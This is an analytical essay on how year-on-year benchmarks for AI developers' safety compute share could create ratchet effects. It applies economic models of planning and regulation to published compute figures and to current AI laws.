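# Ratchet effects in year-on-year benchmarks for AI developers

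## Annual safety and compute figures, and the benchmarks that could be built on them

A year-on-year benchmark compares an organisation's figure for one year with its figure for the year before. Planners have set such benchmarks for factories, employers for sales staff, and regulators for water and electricity companies. For a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), the figure might be the share of its resources it devotes to making its systems safe, or the amount of computing it uses to make them more capable. These benchmarks are appealing because anyone with two years of figures can tell whether a company reports more safety work than before, even though nobody knows how much is enough.

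Economists who study regulation have long worried about benchmarks of this kind. If a good result this year becomes the minimum for next year, a company that expects this has a reason to do less well than it could. Economists call this weakening of effort the ratchet effect. The rise of the standard itself is called ratcheting up, and it can go on for years without any company holding back because of it. Another problem is that a company's first benchmark depends on its baseline, the past figure from which the scheme measures change, so a company that used to neglect safety begins with an easy target.

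The evidence for ratchet effects comes from planned economies, pay schemes, schools, taxes and regulated industries. Any claim that they would occur among AI developers is an inference from that evidence and from theory, because no AI developer has yet worked under a formal year-on-year benchmark for safety or compute.

### What a benchmark could measure

"Compute" is the field's word for the processing work that specialised chips do. For a single model, engineers count it in arithmetical operations; for a whole company, in hours of chip time. A developer uses compute to train models, to run research experiments and to operate finished models for customers and staff, which engineers call inference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a plain account of the research part: researchers think up ideas and write code to test them, compute runs the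 tests, and neither input gets far without the other. In the model that Tadepalli borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

so a company that doubled its research compute and kept its labour constant would progress about 37% faster. Those exponents describe AI research in general and need not fit safety research. The dependence still explains why anyone would want to benchmark compute: whoever divides up the chips decides, to a large extent, which questions get an answer.

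Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta as the best resourced. California law defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

A benchmark could use any of four figures: the safety share of compute, the safety budget, the number of safety staff, or total training compute. The safety share is the compute used for safety work divided by a total, which has to be stated because 6% of research compute is a very different amount from 6% of all compute, which includes compute used to serve customers. Headcount is the easiest of the safety figures to collect, but it is losing its meaning fastest because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by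 themselves) now do much of the research that staff used to do. Total training compute differs from the other three because a regulator worried about the pace of AI would want it to stay down.

Compute has been growing so fast that the share a developer devotes to safety can easily fall while the amount rises. Epoch AI found that the compute behind frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year in data up to May 2024. If a developer's compute quadruples in a year while its safety share halves from 6% to 3%, its safety compute doubles. A benchmark based on the share would show a steep decline, while one based on the amount would show a large improvement.

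Another problem with totals is that there is no agreed rule for which compute counts as a developer's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is unclear how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business. It also says it is debatable whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals should include the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run the two developers' models for cloud customers, given that the developers share the revenue. If those chips are excluded, a developer could shrink its total by steering customers to a cloud partner, without changing the AI it builds.

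### Three kinds of benchmark

Take a developer whose safety share of research compute was 6% last year and is 7% this year.

A benchmark against the developer's own past asks it to match or beat 6%. It passes by one percentage point.

A fixed benchmark holds every developer to the same level, whatever its history, as proposals for a minimum safety share do. If the level is 10%, the developer, at 7%, falls short by three percentage points.

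A benchmark against peers uses what the other developers did. If four rivals average 5%, the developer passes by two points.

The same conduct passes two of the benchmarks and fails the third, but the benchmarks differ more in what they require a year later. The year-on-year standard is now 7%, set by the developer's own improvement, while the fixed level is still 10%. The peer standard depends on what the four rivals do, and the developer's improvement affects it directly only if the regulator includes the developer in the average. In that case, one point of improvement raises the five-company average by a fifth of a point. Only the year-on-year standard rises by the full amount of the developer's improvement.

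For total training compute, the ratchet works in the opposite direction. If a regulator capped each developer's compute at last year's use, a developer that used less this year would get a smaller allowance next year, while one that used its full allowance would keep it. Offices often spend the rest of their budget in December for the same reason.

Real schemes can fall between these categories. If officials revise a fixed level every few years after seeing what developers achieved, the level is partly a benchmark against the past, and a developer that remembers earlier revisions will treat it as one.

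### The figures that exist

The most useful published figure comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 17 September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by Reuters, reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week, 13 to 20 July. Safety here includes alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), interpretability (working out how models work internally) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

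Anthropic gave a second number, about 12%, and journalists disagree about what it measures. Soni took it as safety's share of the compute used in research that AI carries out itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* give the same reading. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That looks like a looser version of Soni's account, but it refers to computing resources in general instead of research compute, and to monitoring instead of safety work. Either change would matter a good deal in a benchmark. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gives 12% as the share of research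 compute that AI-driven research used, which is not a measure of safety work. Soni's reading is likelier, since three outlets share it and a fourth comes close, but the press accounts alone do not settle the matter.

If Soni is right, the two numbers together have an awkward consequence for any year-on-year comparison. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI-driven research takes a quarter of Anthropic's research compute. For the overall share to come out at 6%, the remaining three quarters must have a safety share of 4%. Now let AI-driven research grow to half of the total, with the 12% and the 4% unchanged. The overall share rises to 8%. The company would have beaten its benchmark by two points without anyone deciding to put more emphasis on safety. The supposition is not far-fetched, because Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February to leading 26% in August,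 as Mint reported. (That is a share of the work and not of the compute.)

Anthropic regards its estimates as conservative. According to Soni, it classified compute as capability when the work advanced safety and capability equally. That choice is defensible, but if such work took another 4% of research compute, splitting it evenly would raise the safety share from 6% to 8%, a bigger change than many regulators would ask for in a year. Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, relays the company's caveat that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Business Today explains that some safety research relies more on human expertise. A team of fifty people reading and debating transcripts may use very little compute.

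A single week is also weak evidence for an annual figure, because one large training run starting or stopping could change the share. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which would help, and intends to give outside evaluators the kind of access its internal risk assessors have so they can monitor such metrics. It has suggested that other developers publish comparable numbers, but concedes that the industry has no standard method for producing them. The September release contains no figures for safety budget or safety staff.

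OpenAI has disclosed less than Anthropic about how it divides its compute, and its disclosures do not match Anthropic's categories. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's estimate for its new monitoring. An overhead of 20% means 20 units of monitoring on top of every 100 units of the work it watches, or about 17% of the two together. Because this figure measures the monitoring of models at work, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of research, the two do not show that OpenAI does three times as much for safety. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that long-term, foundational research accounts for the majority of the company's compute and investment. That research may include safety work, but Chen gave no separate share for it.

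The same article reports that researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", and that, according to several people close to the company, those working outside language models were often refused or given too little to be useful. This matters more for benchmarks than Chen's figure does, because it means that a handful of people decide the split of compute, can change it, and would be the ones to respond to a benchmark on it. They can set a safety share directly, whereas hospital managers, for example, can only influence a mortality rate.

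In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would give 20% of the compute it had secured so far to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never fulfilled the promise and that executives turned down the team's requests for compute. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk, because the 20% was based on compute secured by July 2023 and the company's total kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of all the AI compute in operation in the world.

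### What the law requires developers to report

None of the three main sets of rules for frontier developers turns these figures into a benchmark.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must review it once a year. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The Act does not require a safety share, a safety budget or a count of safety staff, and it sets no level of spending or yearly increase. The annual review covers the text of the framework. However, the Act penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework,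 so a company that wrote a spending figure into the document could be penalised for missing it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes starting with these frameworks to introduce verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a regular, externally audited account of how a developer divides its compute.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not cover spending, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports.

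The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering this subject. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models commit to giving the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money and compute, but the code sets no amounts. Signatories also record how much compute they used to train each model, and the EU's AI Office can request that record. An official could compare these records year by year, but the code does not require anyone to do so and sets no limit on growth.

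California and the EU both use fixed thresholds of training compute, 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the EU, to decide which developers or models fall under their stricter rules. A developer above the threshold has the same duties whether its compute rose or fell since the previous year.

### The concern in four premises

A year-on-year benchmark for AI developers is thus a possibility and not yet a rule. The worry about it rests on four premises.

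1. Someone rewards the figure. A higher safety share, or lower compute use, gets the developer something it wants or spares it something it fears.
2. This year's figure raises next year's benchmark.
3. The developer foresees this and cares about next year.
4. The figure tracks real work, so that a developer can report more only by doing more.

Suppose the benchmark is 6% and the developer could reach 9% this year. If it reports 9%, it earns any credit available for the higher figure but must reach 9% again next year, perhaps in the middle of a training run that needs every chip. If it reports 7%, it still passes and can use the other two points to show improvement later. When all four premises hold, reporting 7% can be better for the developer, which then does two points less safety work this year than it could have.

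Without the first premise, the developer has no reason to care about the benchmark. Without the second, as when the benchmark is permanently fixed, the developer gains nothing by saving improvements for later. Without the third, the benchmark ratchets up but there is no ratchet effect, because the developer still does its best, at least until it learns how the scheme works.

The third premise is the most plausible for AI developers, since companies that commit to chips and data centres years ahead can surely anticipate a rule based on the previous year's figures. The first two have no basis in current law, but they could come to hold informally once a developer publishes the same measurement every few months and journalists, investors and legislators start comparing each number with the last.

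The fourth is the least secure, because Anthropic's share depends on how its staff classify mixed work. A developer under pressure could raise its own share by relabelling existing projects as safety work without changing what anyone does. This changes the problem, because a company that can report a better figure without doing more safety work has less need to ration its improvements. The analysis first assumes that the figures are accurate, so the developer chooses only how much work to do, and later drops that assumption.

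## How a benchmark that follows past performance weakens the incentive to improve

Suppose for now that the published figures are accurate and that a regulator is choosing between two schemes. Both give the developer the same reward for each point by which it beats its benchmark, but one keeps the benchmark fixed and the other raises it after a good year. The ratchet effect is how much less the developer does under the second scheme because it expects its own results to raise the benchmark.

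### What counts as a ratchet effect

The idea comes from the study of planned economies. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) traces the phrase "ratchet principle" to Berliner's 1957 work on managers under central planning. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) describes how the planner revises a firm's incentive scheme based on its results, so firms underproduce to avoid demanding schemes in the future.

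Underproducing to keep future targets low is different from pleading for an easy target. A manager who persuades the planners that the factory can produce little gets a low target. *The new Soviet incentive model*, economist Martin Weitzman's 1976 article on a Soviet bonus reform, treats this as a separate, static problem that distorts what managers claim. The ratchet distorts what they produce once they have the target. A developer therefore shows a ratchet effect when it shelves a safety project it could run this year to keep next year's benchmark down, but not when it lobbies for a low starting benchmark.

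A rising standard does not prove a ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) used nine annual surveys of managers and found strong evidence that companies raise targets after good performance. But managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier, and the paper rejected the ratchet effect for this group.

"Ratchet" has two other common uses. In 1961 Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described British public spending as a ratchet because it rose after periods of crisis. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the historian Robert Higgs extended the idea to large bureaucracies that governments create for a temporary need and then struggle to dismantle. Both uses concern irreversibility, and neither involves anyone underperforming to influence a target.

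Under the Paris Agreement, each country's new climate pledge must go beyond its current one, and countries take stock of their joint progress every five years. Supporters call this "ratcheting" and have high hopes for it. Gallier and Sturm warn that it could backfire, because a country that knows its next pledge must be higher has a reason to start low. Starting low for this reason would be the ratchet effect, as distinct from the intended rise in pledges.

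### Weitzman's model

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, turned the planners' habit into a model of a firm that looks many years ahead. In its simplest form it has two rules:

reward = b × (performance − benchmark)

next year's benchmark = this year's benchmark + λ × (performance − benchmark)

Here b is the value to the developer of each point above the benchmark, whether in money, lighter inspection or good publicity. The developer loses the same value for each point below. The adjustment rate, λ, is the fraction of this year's over-performance that the regulator adds to next year's benchmark. If the benchmark is a 6% safety share and the developer reaches 9%, the next benchmark is 6.6% at λ = 0.2, 7.5% at λ = 0.5 and 9% at λ = 1, which is a pure year-on-year benchmark.

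The model also uses a yearly discount rate, r, which measures how much less the developer values a reward that arrives a year later. At r = 10%, the developer values $110 next year the same as $100 now.

Now let the developer add one point to its safety share for a single year and then return to its old level. It earns b at once. Next year its benchmark is higher by λ, which costs it bλ. Because it beats that higher benchmark by less (or misses it by more), the benchmark then rises by less than it otherwise would, and part of the increase wears off. What remains a year later is λ(1−λ), then λ(1−λ)², and so on. The developer discounts each loss by the number of years it has to wait:

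bλ/(1+r) + bλ(1−λ)/(1+r)² + bλ(1−λ)²/(1+r)³ + …

Each term is (1−λ)/(1+r) times the one before, so the series adds up to bλ/(r+λ). Subtracting this from the b that the developer earned at the start leaves

lasting incentive = b − bλ/(r+λ) = b·r/(r+λ)

Without discounting, the later losses add up to exactly b for any λ above zero, so the developer eventually gives back everything it earned. It has in effect received an interest-free loan, which it repays after 1/λ years on average, and it benefits only from the delay. The average delay is five years with λ = 0.2 and one year with λ = 1.

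A permanent improvement leads to the same formula. A developer that permanently raises its share by a point bears the extra cost every year, but its yearly reward for that point falls from b to b(1−λ), then to b(1−λ)², as the benchmark catches up.

In principle, a benchmark can rise on a timetable without creating a ratchet effect. If the regulator adds half a point every year regardless of results, the developer faces a tougher standard, but nothing it does this year changes that increase, so its incentive to do more is the same as before. Pledges under the Paris Agreement are different, because each country's last pledge is the minimum for its next one.

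### A five-point example

How much safety work the developer does depends on the cost of that work as well as on the incentive. Suppose the total cost grows with the square of the extra points of safety share, so that each point costs more than the last. The developer adds points until the next one would cost more than it brings in. The number of extra points is then proportional to the incentive, so halving the incentive halves the extra work.

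Suppose a developer would devote 6% of its research compute to safety with no scheme and 11% under a fixed benchmark, an increase of 5 percentage points. Under a moving benchmark, the increase would be 5·r/(r+λ) percentage points.

| Adjustment rate (λ) | Extra points at r = 10% | Extra points at r = 30% | Extra points at r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed benchmark) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
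| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 (pure year-on-year) | 0.45 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

At a discount rate of 10%, the pure year-on-year benchmark (λ = 1) eliminates more than nine tenths of the extra safety work. Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 0.2 removes 3.3 points, and moving from 0.2 to 1 removes only another 1.2. A regulator who chose λ = 0.2 as a compromise would therefore lose two thirds of the benefit.

A larger reward could make up the loss, but at λ = 1 and r = 10%, the regulator would have to multiply b by 11 to get the 5 points back. The developer would then also lose 11 times as much for each point it fell short in a bad year.

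The exact figures depend on how fast costs rise. If the total cost grew with the cube of the extra points instead of the square, a developer at λ = 1 and r = 10% would add 1.5 points rather than 0.45, which is still 70% less than it would add without the ratchet. Steeper costs weaken the ratchet effect because they make a developer's plans less responsive to any incentive.

These results depend even more on whether each benchmark builds on the one before. In Weitzman's rule it does, so an extra point this year raises the benchmark for years. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) uses a simpler model of salespeople, in which the new goal responds to the previous period's sales but carries nothing over from earlier goals. An extra sale then raises only the next goal, by λ. In the notation used here, the incentive is b·(1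 − λ/(1+r)). At λ = 1 this is the same as Weitzman's result, since a pure year-on-year benchmark also carries nothing over from earlier benchmarks. At λ = 0.5 and r = 10%, however, the simpler model produces 2.7 extra points, compared with 0.8 under Weitzman's rule.

So two rules that look similar in a regulation can differ threefold in their effect. Under "last year's benchmark plus half of any over-performance", each benchmark depends on earlier ones, which is not the case under "half of last year's share plus half of a fixed 10%".

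### How far ahead the developer looks

The right-hand column of the table describes a developer that cares little about later years. At r = 100%, it values a reward next year half as much as the same reward today, and even a pure year-on-year benchmark leads it to produce 2.5 extra points.

A discount rate of 100% is far above what banks charge, but doubt about the future reduces the weight of later losses just as impatience does. Take a developer with an ordinary discount rate of 10% that sees a 45% chance each year of politicians scrapping the scheme. It multiplies next year's loss by 0.55 for the chance that the scheme survives and divides by 1.1 for the delay, so the loss counts for half as much, as it would if r were 100%. A developer that expected the next two years to settle the contest among AI companies might discount just as heavily.

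A developer that halves the value of everything a year away has less reason to hold back because of the ratchet than a more patient developer does, but it also has little reason of its own to fund safety research that will take five years to produce results. It may well do less overall.

If everyone knows when the scheme will end, the effect changes from year to year. In a five-year scheme with λ = 0.2 and r = 10%, the developer adds 2.6 points in the first year, then 2.9, 3.4 and 4.1, and the full 5 in the final year, when it has no later benchmark to protect. An official who saw that climb could easily conclude that the scheme was working better each year, when the developer just had fewer future benchmarks to worry about. With λ = 1, the developer adds 0.45 points in each of the first four years and 5 in the last.

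A longer delay before performance affects the benchmark also helps. The Soviet reform that Weitzman analysed in 1976 was meant to fix each enterprise's yearly numbers at the start of a five-year plan. He judged that the longer lag made the dynamic problem considerably less acute but did not remove it. By the same arithmetic, if a developer's benchmark were its own safety share from five years earlier, the loss from an extra point would come five years later and be worth 0.62b today. The developer would add 1.9 points, about four times as many as under a benchmark from the previous year.

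This assumes that the developer stays under the same regulator. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found large ratchet effects in employment experiments, but these nearly vanished when they introduced competition in the labour market. Frontier developers have less room to leave a regulator. They could move some operations, but few would give up customers in California or the European Union to avoid a benchmark.

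Weitzman also assumes that the regulator announces λ and sticks to it. Freixas and colleagues object that planners seldom make such commitments, which raises the separate question of how a regulator will use what it learns about a firm's hidden costs.

### Pass marks, foresight and the developer's own motives

Weitzman's reward is linear, so every point is worth the same, whether it is above or below the benchmark. Many real schemes are closer to a pass mark. Suppose a developer pays a fine if it misses last year's safety share but gets nothing for exceeding it, and each extra point still raises the next benchmark. Unless it has other reasons to do more, the developer stays at 6% for as long as the scheme lasts. A fixed pass mark of 11% with a stiff enough fine would have produced all 5 extra points.

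Pay schemes often mix the two forms. At the Chilean drinks company that Bojilov and colleagues studied, commission on sales goals starts at about 75% of the goal and stops rising at 125%. Above 125%, another sale adds nothing to this part of a salesperson's pay but still counts when the company sets later goals.

A lump sum for reaching the target can also counteract the ratchet effect. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) models a manager who gets a fixed bonus for meeting the target and a further reward for exceeding it. It shows that such a manager produces below capacity only under certain conditions, whereas economists had generally expected this behavior. The formula b·r/(r+λ) is therefore not a safe guide to schemes with a large bonus for reaching the target. In those schemes, the danger may be targets that are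 too high. Weitzman pointed out in 1976 that an enterprise with an overambitious target may be tempted to fail badly, since a poor result lowers the next target. Similarly, a developer that is sure to pay the fine may have no reason to narrow its miss from four points to one.

The model also assumes that a developer foresees how its current performance will affect later benchmarks, which people do not always do. *Complexity and the Ratchet Effect*, by Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, reports field experiments with 3,000 warehouse workers on a complicated pay scheme. The workers responded strongly to the incentives but showed only a very small ratchet effect. The published version, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality* (2025), concludes that complexity had made parts of the scheme opaque, so workers ignored those parts and worked harder than fully rational workers would have. By contrast,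 the Chilean salespeople, who had had years to learn how their company set goals, adjusted their sales as soon as the rules changed.

AI developers are probably more like the salespeople. A safety share is a single number that a few executives control, and they can pay someone to work out λ. Without a published formula, this may still take them a few years, and until then their behaviour will depend on the adjustment rate they expect. If they don't believe a regulator's promise to leave the benchmark alone, the full ratchet effect could occur even if the benchmark never moves.

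The developer in the example also has its own reasons to invest in safety, so it would choose 6% even with no scheme. It may want to avoid a scandal, reassure business customers or keep staff who care about safety. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the ratchet cannot reduce this 6%. The lasting incentive b·r/(r+λ) may be tiny, but it is never negative, so at worst a year-on-year scheme has almost no effect.

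That reassurance fails if the benchmark can rise but never fall. Suppose a developer that normally just meets its benchmark wants to run a large safety project for one year, adding a point to its share. The project would permanently raise the benchmark by λ, costing the developer bλ/r. With λ = 0.2 and r = 10%, the cost is 2b, twice what the extra point earns. The developer might cancel a project it would have run without the scheme.

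Gallier and Sturm found this kind of effect in a laboratory experiment. Participants repeatedly divided money between a private account and a shared fund that benefited their whole group. Some chose freely, some had to contribute at least as much as in the previous round, and some had to contribute strictly more each round. Both rules lowered contributions in the early rounds, and the later increases were too small to make up for it, so the groups with rising minimums ended up with less in the fund than those with no rule. Standard theory had predicted the same total in all three cases.

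The researchers attribute much of this to fear of free-riders, because a participant who starts generously cannot cut back when others give little. A developer that doubts its rivals will match its safety work has the same reason to start low. People who study companies may fairly object that participants in a laboratory game have little at stake, while a real developer has customers, staff and a reputation to protect, which give it reasons to do more than the minimum.

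### Shares and amounts when compute grows quickly

So far the developer's total research compute has been held constant. Suppose instead that it quadruples every year, roughly the pace that Epoch AI found for frontier models. A developer that uses 100 units this year, 6 of them for safety, would then use 400 next year.

The developer needs 24 units next year to meet a benchmark set at last year's share, but only 6 units, or 1.5% of its research compute, to meet one set at last year's amount. It can therefore meet the second benchmark even if its safety share falls by three quarters.

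The ratchet weakens the incentive much less when the benchmark is set on the amount of safety compute than when it is set on safety's share of research compute. Growth in research compute doesn't change the formula for a share, because a point added to the benchmark this year is still a point next year. An amount added to the benchmark, however, becomes a smaller share of research compute as the total grows. Suppose the reward is b for each percentage point of that year's research compute by which the developer beats the benchmark, and λ = 1. One extra unit of safety compute, equal to one point this year, earns b. It also raises next year's benchmark by one unit, but research compute has quadrupled by then, so the unit is worth only a quarter of a point and the discounted loss is 0.23b. The developer keeps 77% of the incentive and adds 3.9 points, compared with 0.45 under a benchmark on the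 share.

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a benchmark on the amount acts like a benchmark on the share with the discount rate raised from r to (1+r)g − 1. For fourfold growth and r = 10%, the raised rate is 340%.

A regulator can require developers to match either last year's amount of safety compute or last year's share of total compute. Requiring the same amount leaves the incentive to improve mostly intact, but is so easy to meet that it hardly works as a minimum. Requiring the same share is more demanding, but removes most of the reason to exceed the minimum. Which fault is worse depends on the kind of safety work. Monitoring AI agents takes more compute as the agents do more, so a falling share could mean that a developer is monitoring less of their activity. Research that relies mainly on people reading and arguing may need no more chips when the company's total quadruples,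 so requiring a constant share for that work would make little sense.

Growth in compute can also look like a ratchet effect. If the price of a chip-hour holds steady, an extra point of safety share costs four times as much next year as this year. Unless the reward grows too, the developer in the example would cut its extra safety work from 5 points to 1.25 even under a completely fixed benchmark. An investigator who saw only this drop might wrongly attribute it to a ratchet effect.

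Using amounts instead of shares has an advantage only while compute keeps growing. If compute levelled off, g would fall to 1 and the extra safety work under a year-on-year benchmark would drop to 0.45 points, the same as with a share. Developers order chips and data centres years ahead, so they would probably foresee the slowdown before the regulator did, and could begin to hold back on safety work in the last year of rapid growth.

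## Why regulators raise their demands on firms that do well

In Weitzman's model the regulator follows a formula, so a developer can work out how far next year's benchmark will rise. Most regulators have no formula, so they watch what a firm achieves, estimate what it could achieve, and ask for more next time. If a developer raises its safety share from 6% to 12% and still releases its models on schedule, an official can reasonably conclude that 12% was achievable all along, and perhaps that 15% is too.

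This version of the ratchet effect depends on the firm knowing what it would cost to improve and the regulator not knowing. A good result therefore reveals information that the firm would rather keep private.

### What a good year gives away

Freixas and colleagues modelled the problem with one planner, one firm and two years. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, while the planner knows only the odds. Each year the planner offers a lump sum plus a bonus for every unit of output, and the firm decides how much to produce. The planner sees the first year's output before writing the second year's offer.

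A low-productivity firm produces whatever is most profitable in the first year, because the planner will pay it just enough to keep operating in the second year whatever it did in the first. If a high-productivity firm does the same, the planner recognises that it is productive and sets second-year terms that leave it no surplus. If it instead produces only as much as a low-productivity firm would, it gives up some profit in the first year but gets easier terms in the second.

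The firm therefore compares what it loses this year by hiding what it can do with what it gains next year, after discounting. When the loss is small, the firm always hides and the planner learns nothing, which economists call pooling. When the loss exceeds any possible gain, the firm shows what it can do, which they call separation. Between these cases, it hides some of the time, just often enough to keep the planner uncertain.

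A larger bonus makes hiding more expensive, because the firm forgoes more money on each unit it doesn't produce. In the paper's worked example, where production costs rise with the square of output, the cost of hiding rises with the square of the bonus. Suppose the high type is twice as productive as the low type and the discount rate is 10%. To be sure that the high type reveals its productivity, the planner has to set the first-year bonus about 35% above what it would pay if it already knew the firm's productivity. If the high type is only 10% more productive, the bonus has to be more than three times what the planner would pay with that knowledge, because the high type can pass for the low type by producing only slightly less.

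The planner can also set first-year terms so tough that only a high-productivity firm would accept them. Freixas and colleagues show that this is sometimes the best policy over two years, even when a planner with a one-year horizon would want both high- and low-productivity firms to produce.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, replaced the two types of firm with a continuous range. The regulator in their model sees what a project cost, but not whether a low cost came from natural efficiency or hard work. They proved that no first-year reward scheme can get every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

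A firm can always gain by pretending to be very slightly less efficient than it is, unless the regulator offers a large reward for good first-year results. In the first year the firm loses almost no profit, because a tiny change from its most profitable choice barely reduces profit. The next year, the regulator sets terms for a slightly costlier firm, and the firm keeps the whole difference.

A large reward meant for efficient firms also attracts high-cost firms, which can strain for one year to look efficient, collect the reward, and quit before the terms get tougher. Laffont and Tirole's proof depends on the assumption that firms can leave at any time. They conclude that a regulator who cannot make lasting promises has to use "low-powered" incentives, in which pay depends only weakly on results.

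### Two labs and one regulator

Suppose a regulator runs a voluntary safety scheme for AI labs. Membership is worth 20 units a year to each lab, perhaps because it gives access to government contracts. Each percentage point of research compute devoted to safety costs lab A 1 unit and lab B 2 units. The regulator knows that both kinds of lab exist but can't tell which is which. It wants as much safety work as it can get without driving labs out of the scheme.

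If the regulator knew the labs' costs, it would ask A for 20% and B for 10%, which would cost each lab exactly what membership is worth. In year one it doesn't know their costs, so it asks both for 10%. B breaks even, while A spends 10 units on a membership worth 20 and comes out 10 ahead.

Now the regulator offers a reward to any lab that shows 15% in year one. The five extra points would cost A 5 units. Showing them would also reveal that A is the low-cost lab, so the regulator would ask it for 20% in year two and its yearly gain of 10 units would disappear. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 10/1.1, or about 9.1 units, today.

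| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of showing 15% in year one | 5 | 10 |
| Year-two gain given up, in today's value | 9.1 | 0 |
| Smallest reward worth accepting | 14.1 | 10 |

Lab B, which has the higher costs, will deliver the 15% share for less money than A. B has no year-two gain to protect, because the regulator would have asked it for 10% and left it no profit. If B poses as A, the regulator will ask it for 20%, which would cost it 40 units, so it will leave the scheme. A reward of 14.1 therefore gives B a profit of 4.1 for posing as A for one year. If the regulator realises that both labs will take the money, it can't use a 15% share to tell them apart, and it is back to asking for 10%.

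The regulator could separate the labs by demanding a bigger jump. If it rewards only a lab that shows 20% in year one, A needs a reward of at least 19.1 units and B needs at least 20, so a reward of 19.5 attracts A alone. But the regulator then pays almost twice what the extra safety work costs A. The problem gets worse as the labs become more alike. If B's cost per point were 1.1 instead of 2, the regulator would ask both for about 18% in year one, and it could tell them apart only by demanding a jump to nearly 35%. Laffont and Tirole reach the same conclusion for many closely spaced types of firm, where separating every firm from its neighbours requires absurdly extreme results.

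The regulator also cannot save money by asking for 20% from the start with no reward and hoping that only A will stay, because A would leave too. If A refuses, the regulator will mistake it for B, and A can rejoin next year at 10% and gain 10. A would therefore stay only for a payment of at least 9.1.

The regulator lacks commitment, a binding promise not to use what it learns from a lab's performance to tighten that lab's terms. If it could promise to ask for 10% in year two whatever happened in year one, A would show 15% for any reward above 5 units and B would refuse any reward below 10, so a reward of 6 would separate them. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator who can commit does best to offer the same terms in both years and ignore what it learned in the first.

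The example is sensitive to its assumptions about how patient the firms are and whether they can leave. At a discount rate of 100%, A's future loss shrinks to 5 and the payment it needs to reveal itself falls to 10, at which point B no longer profits by posing as A. In a compulsory scheme, B wouldn't pose as A, because it would be stuck with a 20% demand that cost it 20 units more than it could bear. Quick exits are therefore a problem for voluntary arrangements like the European code of practice, and much less so for a law like California's. Even under compulsion, though, A would still need 14.1 units to reveal itself.

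Averages can hide all this. When firms are similar and the regulator sets one target for all of them, Laffont and Tirole find cases where average effort is as high as it would be with commitment, even though the least efficient firms work too hard and the most efficient ones do too little. The two labs have the same problem, because 10% is the most B can manage but only half of what A could do, and nobody outside can see A's spare capacity.

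### Why regulators seldom tie their own hands

Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely make this promise, even though it would save so much money. A planner can usually rewrite the terms later, so firms may not believe the promise. The planner's successor may not feel bound by it. Writing years of terms in advance is expensive, and new information may arrive that anyone would want to use. Laffont and Tirole add that some new tasks and technologies are impossible to describe in advance. *Fragile Commitments*, a 1992 article on public utilities, cites the economist Thomas Schelling's definition of bargaining power as the "power to bind oneself". Elected governments have little of that power, because each can undo what the last one promised.

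All of these reasons are stronger for AI than usual. Hardly anyone would want a regulator to promise in 2026 that it will leave safety requirements alone until 2031, no matter what the models of 2029 do. Developers know this, so they would have good reason to discount such a promise even if the regulator made it sincerely.

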